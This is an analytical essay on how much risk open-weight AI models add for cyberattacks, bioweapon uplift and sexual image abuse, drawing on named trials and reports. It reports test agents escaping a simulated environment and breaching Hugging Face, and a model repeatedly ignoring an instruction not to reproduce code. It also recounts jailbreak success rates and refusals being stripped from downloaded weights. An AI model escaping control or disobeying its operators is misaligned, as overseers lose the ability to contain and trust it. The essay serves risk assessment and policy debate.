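By October, GLM-5.3 had gone further than earlier open-weight models. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to Pogorelec, it refused none and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. That result doesn't show how often it failed. Closed models had shown the same progression since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

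When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway. This weakness could cause problems for both attackers and defenders. A security team that gives such a model access to its systems can't be sure the model will follow its instructions.

### Anthropic's report and its critics

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published the most prominent warning about GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that the same abilities can help defenders.

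Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells access to closed models and competes with cheaper open-weight ones, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would speed up attacks. Supporters of open weights can have a commercial interest too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more American open-weight models and whose chips people need to run them.

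Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic counted 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six is well within chance. The American and Japanese scores on ExploitBench support the same rough parity, so the finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days before Anthropic's report came out.

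The comparison of safeguards is less informative, partly because Anthropic chose the methods and was comparing a rival's safeguards with its own. Even a perfect score would have provided limited reassurance, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI makes this point about GLM-5.2, whose refusals held up fairly well when testers only changed the wording of their requests.

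Nathan Lambert, whose lecture on open models describes their licences, objected that the warnings had run ahead of events. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. In Blanco's account, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. (Anthropic itself had opposed a blanket ban in July.)

Lambert's observation is evidence against the prediction that a wave of attacks would come within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about the following year. Victims often discover an intrusion months after it began, and investigators may be unable to tell which model the attacker ran on his own machines. Criminals also need time to build tools around a new model. Still, a warning is of little use if no period without reported attacks, however long, could count against it, so people who issue one should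 say what they expect to see and by when.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps. An open-source agent can run a closed model, and Axios doesn't name the model used. The case is therefore good evidence of automated attacks on a government, but it doesn't show whether an open-weight model was involved.

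The Japanese institute's report mentions a clearer example, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over. The model ran on the victim's hardware, and no AI company could see what the attackers asked it. No closed model offers criminals this combination. 日本時事新聞's description of the report gives no figure for the damage.

Misuse of closed models is documented in more detail. Saxe points to two Anthropic reports on attackers who used AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion semi-autonomously. One describes the first known espionage campaign of this kind. CrowdStrike has documented attackers who used AI to write malware, and Google has documented others who used it to write small programs during an operation.

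Anthropic can see what its customers do and publishes some of the misuse it catches. Nobody can monitor downloaded models this way, so fewer of the known cases would involve open-weight models even if criminals used both kinds equally. The known cases therefore don't show that criminals prefer closed models. There are still reasons to think closed models did dominate until recently, since they were better at long tasks and didn't require users to have their own hardware.

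Saxe's main argument is that those records deter attackers. An attacker who uses a closed service leaves a log of his targets and methods, which may identify him later even if the service didn't recognise the attack at the time. Saxe believes the risk of being identified had kept many attackers away from the best AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it identifies a danger of publishing weights that tests of refusals miss.

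In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a simulated environment for building attacks escaped and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. It was the best-known AI break-in of the summer, and no criminal was behind it. OpenAI lost control of its models even though they are closed, but keeping the weights private let it stop the agents and change them afterwards.

When Hugging Face then tried to investigate, safeguards on American closed models blocked the work, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, Axios reports. An investigator has to examine the attacker's programs and retrace what the attacker did, and an automatic filter can confuse this with an attack. The open-weight model had a real marginal benefit here because the closed models were of no use when the company needed them. This is a single case, and Hugging Face has a business interest in open models.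 Closed providers could also remove much of this advantage by giving security teams faster access to less restricted versions.

### Phishing, voice cloning and long scams

None of these tests measured whether a model can deceive a person, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities. We therefore can't infer from the lag of four to seven months in hacking how well open-weight models forge emails.

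Writing a believable email is also much easier than exploiting a browser. Open-weight models could write one years ago, so a more capable release adds little to what a fraudster already has. Closed services don't do much to stop fraudsters either, because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists. For a single message, the marginal risk of a new open-weight model is probably small compared with any recent baseline.

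Publishing a model's weights removes far more protection against long scams than against a single scam email. In a romance or investment fraud, someone talks to the victim for weeks before asking for money. A company that hosts a model can look across many conversations, notice that one customer is courting 300 people with the same life story, and close the account. Saxe expects criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to run these conversations in natural language with very little supervision. He cites no case, but his reasoning is plausible.

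A model can make a fraud gang more dangerous even if it is less persuasive than the gang's workers, because it lets them reach more people. Suppose a gang has 20 workers who each talk to ten people at a time, or 200 in all. With a model, each worker can supervise 100 conversations, but the model is only half as persuasive as a worker. The gang now reaches 2,000 people at a time and succeeds half as often with each, so it robs five times as many. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the model had made the gang less dangerous.

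Voice cloning needs a separate assessment because it depends on speech models. Publishing the weights of a text model like GLM-5.3 doesn't make it easier to imitate someone's voice, though a gang could use a text model and a speech model together. Publishing the weights of a speech model removes safeguards, because a closed service can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed and keep a record of who made each recording.

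Banks and companies have other defences against fraud besides email filters. A bank can delay a large payment to a new account, and a company can require a phone call to a known number before it changes a supplier's bank details. These measures also work against human fraudsters, so they are worth having even if the forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong. They work badly against a long scam, because by the end the victim wants the payment to go through and may lie to the bank.

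### Is the added risk of flaw-finding still low?

The low rating from February 2024 depended on three things: nobody knew of a successful malicious use, closed services couldn't reliably recognise misuse, and defenders had better access to the tools.

The public record of attacks has changed only a little. Attackers now use open-weight models, but the record doesn't include a serious attack that clearly began with a flaw such a model found. The models' ability to find flaws has changed far more. In 2024 the evidence for it was one piece of faulty code that both an open and a closed model could recognise. In 2026 GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models on a test of real programs.

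Developers of closed models still struggle to tell a defender's request from an attacker's, but they now restrict their strongest models to registered organisations, and they keep logs. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives up more protection against misuse than it did when the comparison was between ChatGPT and Llama 2.

The third holds for some defenders. Large companies can scan their code with any model and have staff to repair the flaws it finds. Saxe thinks defenders have so far repaired such flaws far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. But a hospital gains nothing from finding more flaws in old equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

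For finding software flaws, a risk rating of "moderate, with wide uncertainty" fits this evidence better than "low", though the net effect could still be beneficial if maintainers fix most of the flaws the models find. The rating should be higher for building working attacks. Between June and August 2026, open-weight models went from no top-level results on ExploitBench to eight, at a cost almost any criminal could afford. That is a considerable increase in risk over earlier open-weight models for anyone who is slow to install fixes. For long intrusions, the added risk looks moderate for poorly defended networks and is largely untested for well-defended ones. For phishing and voice cloning, it remains unproven.

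These ratings compare GLM-5.3 with what people could download before it, so the next release may deserve lower ratings even if it is more dangerous. It would help to know how many of Z.ai's 2,436 flaws now have a fix, how soon real attacks follow a fix, and whether that interval has shortened since August.

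## Do open-weight models help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Nobody has documented a major biological or chemical attack that AI made possible. Security firms can study real computer break-ins, but the evidence on these weapons comes from written tests, trials with volunteers and arguments about what holds attackers back.

The question covers three uses. Someone might use a model to find and understand published science, where the alternative is a search engine or a library. They might ask it for help when an experiment goes wrong, where the alternative is an experienced colleague. Or they might use a specialised model, trained on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, to design biological material. Most people who could use such a design are trained scientists who already have other software.

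Each of these uses needs its own evidence. A model can answer written questions better than a virologist, and a beginner who follows its advice can still ruin the experiment. A trial with beginners doesn't measure how much a design tool would help a trained scientist.

### Finding and understanding information

The first careful trials found little evidence that language models helped participants. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that teams who planned a hypothetical attack with a language model did not do significantly better than teams with only the internet. OpenAI published a similar result that month from 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both trials used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

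Better models changed the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the roughly fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier (95% interval: 2.6 to 6.9 times). Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did longer computer tasks. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices using them, which suggests that people were not getting the most out of them.

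Zhang and colleagues name only closed models, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Withholding a model's weights would therefore have protected less in 2025 than one might hope. That may have changed, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. If those safeguards work, publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives up more protection.

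Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the fullest recent scores for open-weight models. The company published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November and compared it with 12 others.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Best open-weight model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| Advanced biology problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
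| Practical virology, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61% |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 408 | None (guessing gives 25%) | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | 62.4% |

The human figures in the first four rows come from specialists. Even the weakest of the 13 models beat those specialists on the molecular biology and pathogen tests. Another model at the same level therefore adds little to what people can already download, however much models have improved since 2023.

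The chemistry row is much weaker evidence because it comes from a multiple-choice test of background knowledge, with no expert score for comparison. None of the trials with participants described here covers chemical weapons, so the evidence doesn't support a confident rating of the chemical weapons risk, whether high or low.

Reflection AI also ran a small planning trial, one of the few to test open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hypothetical biological threat, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An outside expert scored the plans. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

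Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The seventeen scores of zero suggest that most people got little out of five hours with either model. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift over the internet, and groups of ten are too small to estimate how often someone would do as well as the one Kimi user. That person matters more than the median because the harm needs only one success. Nobody carried out the plans, so even a high score wouldn't show that a plan works.

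The company rated Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. That may well be right, but such comparisons can let total risk rise gradually from release to release.

Refusals offer little reassurance, even in models where no one has removed them. When 13 models were given 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of them, but ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk once its refusals are removed.

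### Help in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

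About half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests). Everyone worked alone, without a teacher or supplied instructions, on five harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

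Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Almost nobody had expected this. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 27% with AI and 12% without.

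Nine successes are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, which they added afterwards, AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

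The models caused part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right materials from a list before any practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical stage with a combination that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 rather than 21% of the 56.

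The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% could overstate how well the average novice would do. Still, much of what had looked like clumsiness by the novices was due to bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The trial's participants couldn't use open-weight models. But the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they are probably more capable than anything the participants had in the summer of 2025. The missing classifiers also made the trial's conditions more like running a downloaded model than using an ordinary chatbot. A repeat with a current open-weight model might find a larger effect, and the 2025 null result is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

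### Materials, skill and what would settle the argument

Sceptics say that materials and skill remain the main barriers, because an attacker needs equipment, supplies, a place to work unnoticed and practical experience, and a text model provides none of these. The laboratory trial supports them in one respect. Hong and colleagues gave people a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, yet about 94% failed to complete the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and supplies and make the steps work together.

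Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge", or unwritten know-how, lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills.

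The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But most people still failed the harder tasks after eight weeks of steady work. Even if Jia and colleagues are right about skill, people would still need materials, so checks by the companies that sell them are useful whatever AI can do.

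The two sides also disagree about how much a modest gain matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt an attack, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000. That would mean one extra attack about every 250 years. If each attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is still 4,000 lives a year. Nobody knows the true values, and the expected loss is proportional to each of them. People who disagree about whether a 1.4-fold increase is alarming may be assuming different numbers of deaths or attempts.

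*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026 and written by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur. It also describes two hypothetical scenarios and examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors (including platforms that host open-weight models) and governments could contribute. Falsifiable predictions are more useful than a general warning because events can prove them wrong. But predictions about how an attack will happen are hard to test until there has been one, so years without an attack would do little to settle whether the risk was exaggerated.

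### Specialised models for design

Biologists also use models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released one, Evo 2, in 2025. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and anyone can download its weights. It can help researchers predict which changes in a human gene cause disease. The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would perform poorly on such viruses, and they found that it did.

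The trials with novices don't measure how dangerous a model like this is. The relevant risk is misuse by a trained scientist who already has design software, so the danger depends on whether the model lets him do something he otherwise couldn't. Refusals are also irrelevant, because the model processes DNA sequences and doesn't hold conversations. The main safeguard inside the model is its developers' decision to exclude some data from training. That safeguard may not be very durable, because much genome data is public and a skilled team could find what the developers excluded more easily than it could find expert-written text on weapons.

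The line between text models and specialised ones is getting less clear. General AI agents used to give instructions for using design tools, but can now do some of the work themselves, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. This lets people use tools they couldn't have operated themselves, and lets experts try far more designs.

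In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), the pooled risk score for open and closed general models on a biological design task rose from 0.359 when they worked unaided to 0.475 when they had tools and several rounds. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, gained 0.47, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.21. Models that started lower tended to gain more, so a larger gain doesn't mean a model is more dangerous. The models mostly refused requests based on keywords rather than purpose. The tests were run entirely on a computer, so a high score doesn't mean the design would work in a living organism, and someone would still have to make it.

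### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also leave text about dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. If the model never learns certain facts, someone can't get them from it just by removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protection still works once other people have the weights.

They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter had up to two stages:

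1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of biology keywords. About 91% of documents passed, having fewer than two of the terms.
2. A small model read the rest and judged whether each one really contained the unwanted material.

The strict version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The milder version used both stages for the final part of training, where it dropped about 5% of documents, compared with about 9% for the strict version. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

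On one version of a test that uses harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

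The attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle, and say the harmless stand-in material alone cost over $200,000 to produce. They also ran the attacks on their own models, which were small and far from the state of the art.

The main limit of filtering is that models can still use information supplied at run time. Given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this, but every defence failed when the testers combined supplied text with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can read it without a model. That is a fair point about simple facts, but less so about a difficult paper that a beginner would need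 explained.

This limit also helps a vaccine researcher, who can give a filtered model the papers she needs and so loses less than the amount of missing training data might suggest.

Filtering training data suits biology because the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts in a small share of documents, and most users never need them. It suits hacking less well because the skill of finding a flaw in a program is similar to the skill of writing or repairing one. A developer who removed it would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming and at defence. An attacker also supplies the program he wants to attack, so the model gets much of the necessary information at run time. Casper and colleagues list filtering such intertwined abilities as an open question.

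Even in biology, filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that its effects seem to last when it covers a whole scientific field but not when it covers a narrow topic within one. They find the differing results hard to explain because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. Filtering also isn't standard practice yet. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual material from Beam's training data, but it describes filters aimed at individual harms as future work, so they won't apply to Beam.

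## What part do open-weight models play in sexual image abuse?

AI-made sexual images already have many victims, so assessors know that the harm occurs. It is much harder to find out which models people used to make the images.

Sexual images of adults and of children need separate assessments. A sexual image of an adult is abusive if the person shown didn't consent to it, but one of a child is always abusive because children can't consent. The laws and available statistics also differ, although some of the same models and apps can produce both kinds of image.

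### Sexual images of adults

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history of the abuse in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women. By 2024, a campaign group had found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The victims also include students and other people with no public role.

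Victims can suffer psychological harm, lose money and have their reputations damaged, and nobody can guarantee that every copy of an image is gone. Some victims withdraw from the internet because they fear harassment, so the abuse affects free expression as well as privacy. It also affects equality because the targets are overwhelmingly women.

There is no reliable count of the images, but researchers can count some of the models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied publicly shared derivative models meant to depict real people. They relied on the models' names, descriptions, tags and download figures, and generated no images.

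The researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models, from its launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They then took 15,349 of the more popular derivatives of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged by hand whether each was meant to depict a real person.

| What they counted | Result |
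|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | 34,439 |
| Downloads of those models | 14.9 million |
| Those also tagged "sexy" | 4,998 (14.5%) |
| Models of real people in the hand-checked set | About 2,080 of 15,349 |
| Share of these that depict women | 96% |

These figures don't measure how many images were made or how many people were victims. Someone can use one download to make thousands of pictures or none, and many of the models may have produced nothing sexual. Only 123 "Celebrity" tags were as explicit as "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Also, 96% of the models depict women, which would be odd if most users wanted harmless portraits. The study doesn't cover models that people share privately.

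Hawkins and colleagues found that some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Half of the 2,804 uploading accounts had shared only one model each, so the other half had uploaded about 96% of the total. One account had uploaded 975 models.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and works to remove online abuse material, publishes the most detailed counts. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives combined totals for 2024 and 2025, from which one can calculate the number of still images in each year. The 2026 figure comes from *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24.

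| AI-made material that IWF assessed as criminal | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 6,990 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included |

The headline in October 2026 correctly said that there were 40% more images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, possibly because people were moving to video, a shift IWF's analysts noticed that year. The total for the first half of 2026 was about 10% below the total for all of 2024, which still implies a considerably faster rate.

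These counts cover only what the analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), AI-made material is still a relatively small share of the illegal content the organisation deals with. The true amount is certainly higher than the counts show, because much of it circulates in encrypted or closed groups.

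Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that girls appear in 98% of the AI-generated abuse images from early 2026 in which analysts recorded the child's sex. The IWF puts 65% of the AI-made abuse videos from 2025 in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

Some of the children depicted are survivors of earlier abuse. IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser circulated images of her as a small child. Offenders have since trained image models on those pictures and offered the models as free downloads. People can use them to make new images of her without anyone abusing her again, and she has no way to stop this. IWF considers such images a violation of the right to be free from torture and degrading treatment. They also invade her privacy.

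Other victims are schoolchildren, and the offenders are often their classmates. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024 reached more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

Some people argue that wholly synthetic images are harmless, or even a safer substitute for real ones. IWF says there is no evidence of such a benefit, and cites an anonymous survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey covered abuse material in general and had no comparison group, so it can't show that viewing caused the contact. The argument fails anyway for images that depict real children, because those children are harmed whatever the viewer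 does next.

### What the American figures count

American companies must report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It would be easy to conclude that the amount of AI-made material had grown more than twentyfold in a year, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks the 2025 total down as follows:

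| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected material that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who applied AI to an existing abuse file without a written request | Over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
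| Other exploitation, such as abusive chats | Over 3,000 |
| Reports that don't make AI's role clear | Over 133,000 |

Most of the total was therefore old material that Amazon had found while checking data. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blames the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for everything connected with generative AI. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* adds that nearly 80% of the AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made abuse images.

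The problem can also be understated. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, but the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000 as such. The AI-made files are a small share of the tens of millions NCMEC receives each year, but they still represent a lot of abuse. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also mentions more than 275 identified victims.

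NCMEC's breakdown doesn't show which models were used. Even if it did, it would undercount misuse of open-weight models, as the public record of cyberattacks probably does. Companies submit over 99% of reports, based on what they see on their own services. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home appears in the figures only if they later upload something or another person reports them.

IWF can sometimes identify the model from information left in a file, but that information is often missing, so its evidence on open weights comes mainly from what offenders write to each other. In 2026 it still described downloadable models, which it calls open-source, as the "tool of choice" for offenders. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records that identify them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised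 models on one such forum, some of them made to depict known victims. Casper and colleagues also rank modified open-weight models first among the tools offenders use, though neither source gives a percentage.

### Why older image models matter

Sexual image abuse requires only an image model good enough to produce a convincing picture, and such models have been available since 2022. The ability of the best open-weight models in late 2026 to write code and answer science questions contributes almost nothing to this harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open image models of 2021 and 2022 as a step-change because they made misuse possible for people without technical expertise.

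Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month around the end of 2024, about two years after its release. Many of those people surely had legitimate purposes, but the figure shows how long a published model can stay in use when it is small, familiar and able to run on an ordinary computer.

A developer could therefore run every test of cyber and biological ability on a new text model, find nothing alarming, and learn nothing about sexual image abuse. The tests don't need to cover it, because publishing the text model probably wouldn't add to this harm. But the results shouldn't be generalized to all open-weight models. The harm comes from image and video models, which rarely feature in debates about frontier AI, and from thousands of derivatives whose makers run no safety tests.

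But new image and video models do matter. Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, people had downloaded Flux models of real people from Civitai about 722,000 times, nearly matching the 759,000 downloads of comparable Stable Diffusion models since 2022. IWF reports that offenders took up several open video models as soon as developers released them in 2025, the year its count of AI-made videos rose from 13 to 3,443. IWF says only that the new models may have contributed to the rise, since its analysts also changed where they looked. Even so, the baseline for judging a new video model in early 2025 was very different from the baseline for judging another still-image model.

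In Britain it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material, so a developer can't test its image model by modifying it and checking whether it produces such material. The government has announced plans to let designated bodies test models, and the IWF has offered to do this work. But companies have no legal duty to run these tests before a release or to share the results.

### How much is due to open weights?

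Closed models can do serious damage too. In December 2025, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, and the abuse continued into January. The images appeared in public replies, where anyone could see them, including the women themselves. Ding and colleagues also cite reports that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

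People didn't need Grok's weights to make abusive sexual images with it. Most of them would probably never have installed an image model at home, but Grok was already built into a network they used every day. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk of open-weight models as considerable, partly because closed services can enforce limits on such images. The Grok case shows that a company may not enforce them. A closed model with weak safeguards is a much worse baseline than the researchers assumed, so the marginal risk of open weights looks smaller even though people are no safer.

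A third route is "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images for users with no technical skill. Ding and colleagues describe these apps as a multi-million-dollar business. To the user, such an app is a hosted service. Its operator may well be running an open-weight model, but victims and police usually can't tell whether it is.

| Route | Typical user | Who can intervene | What open weights contribute |
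|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's own computer | Committed offenders, and hobbyists interested in one person | Hosting sites before the download, police afterwards | Privacy, permanence and models tailored to one victim |
| Nudify app | Classmates, former partners, strangers | The operator, app stores, advertisers, payment firms | Possibly the model behind the app |
| General closed service | Anyone with an account | The company that runs it | Nothing directly |

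Nobody can work out from the published figures how much of the total comes through each of these routes. Open-weight models probably account for a large part of the AI-made child sexual abuse material produced by committed offenders, since these offenders avoid services that keep records. Their contribution to sexual images of adults and to abuse between classmates is less certain. Models built to depict particular women clearly depend on open weights, but apps and careless closed services could still cause a great deal of harm if there were no open-weight image models.

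Still, xAI could at least correct Grok, whereas nobody can recall Stable Diffusion.

### Where people can reduce the harm

Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that contribute to sexual images made without consent, from training data to payment firms. They argue that most efforts to stop this abuse target one of these at a time, so when one app or model disappears, another replaces it. The routes above also call for different measures. Removing an app from a store, for example, does not affect a man who already has a model on his computer.

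**Training data.** Several large public image collections have contained pornography, intimate images that people never agreed to share, and known child abuse material. Removing these images is worthwhile even if it doesn't change what a model can do, because nobody should copy and use pictures of a child's abuse. But Ding and colleagues cite evidence that models can produce abuse images even after filtering, and people can fine-tune a clean model on new material. Filtering now also cannot change models from 2022. Amazon's checks kept suspected material out of training, but its 1.1 million reports contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (The Star, 2026) quotes an NCMEC director who wanted to know where the data had come from.

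The Oxford study suggests that enforcement by hosting sites can work. Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, reported that it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site made for photorealistic images of minors. Its looser rules on adults banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but not the models that could make them, and tens of thousands of models of real people remained available. Hugging Face required the consent of people depicted and had far fewer such models, although the study still found nearly 200. That gap must partly reflect the sites' different audiences. Because a few accounts upload most of the models, banning the busiest ones could achieve a lot, at least until their owners open new accounts or move elsewhere.

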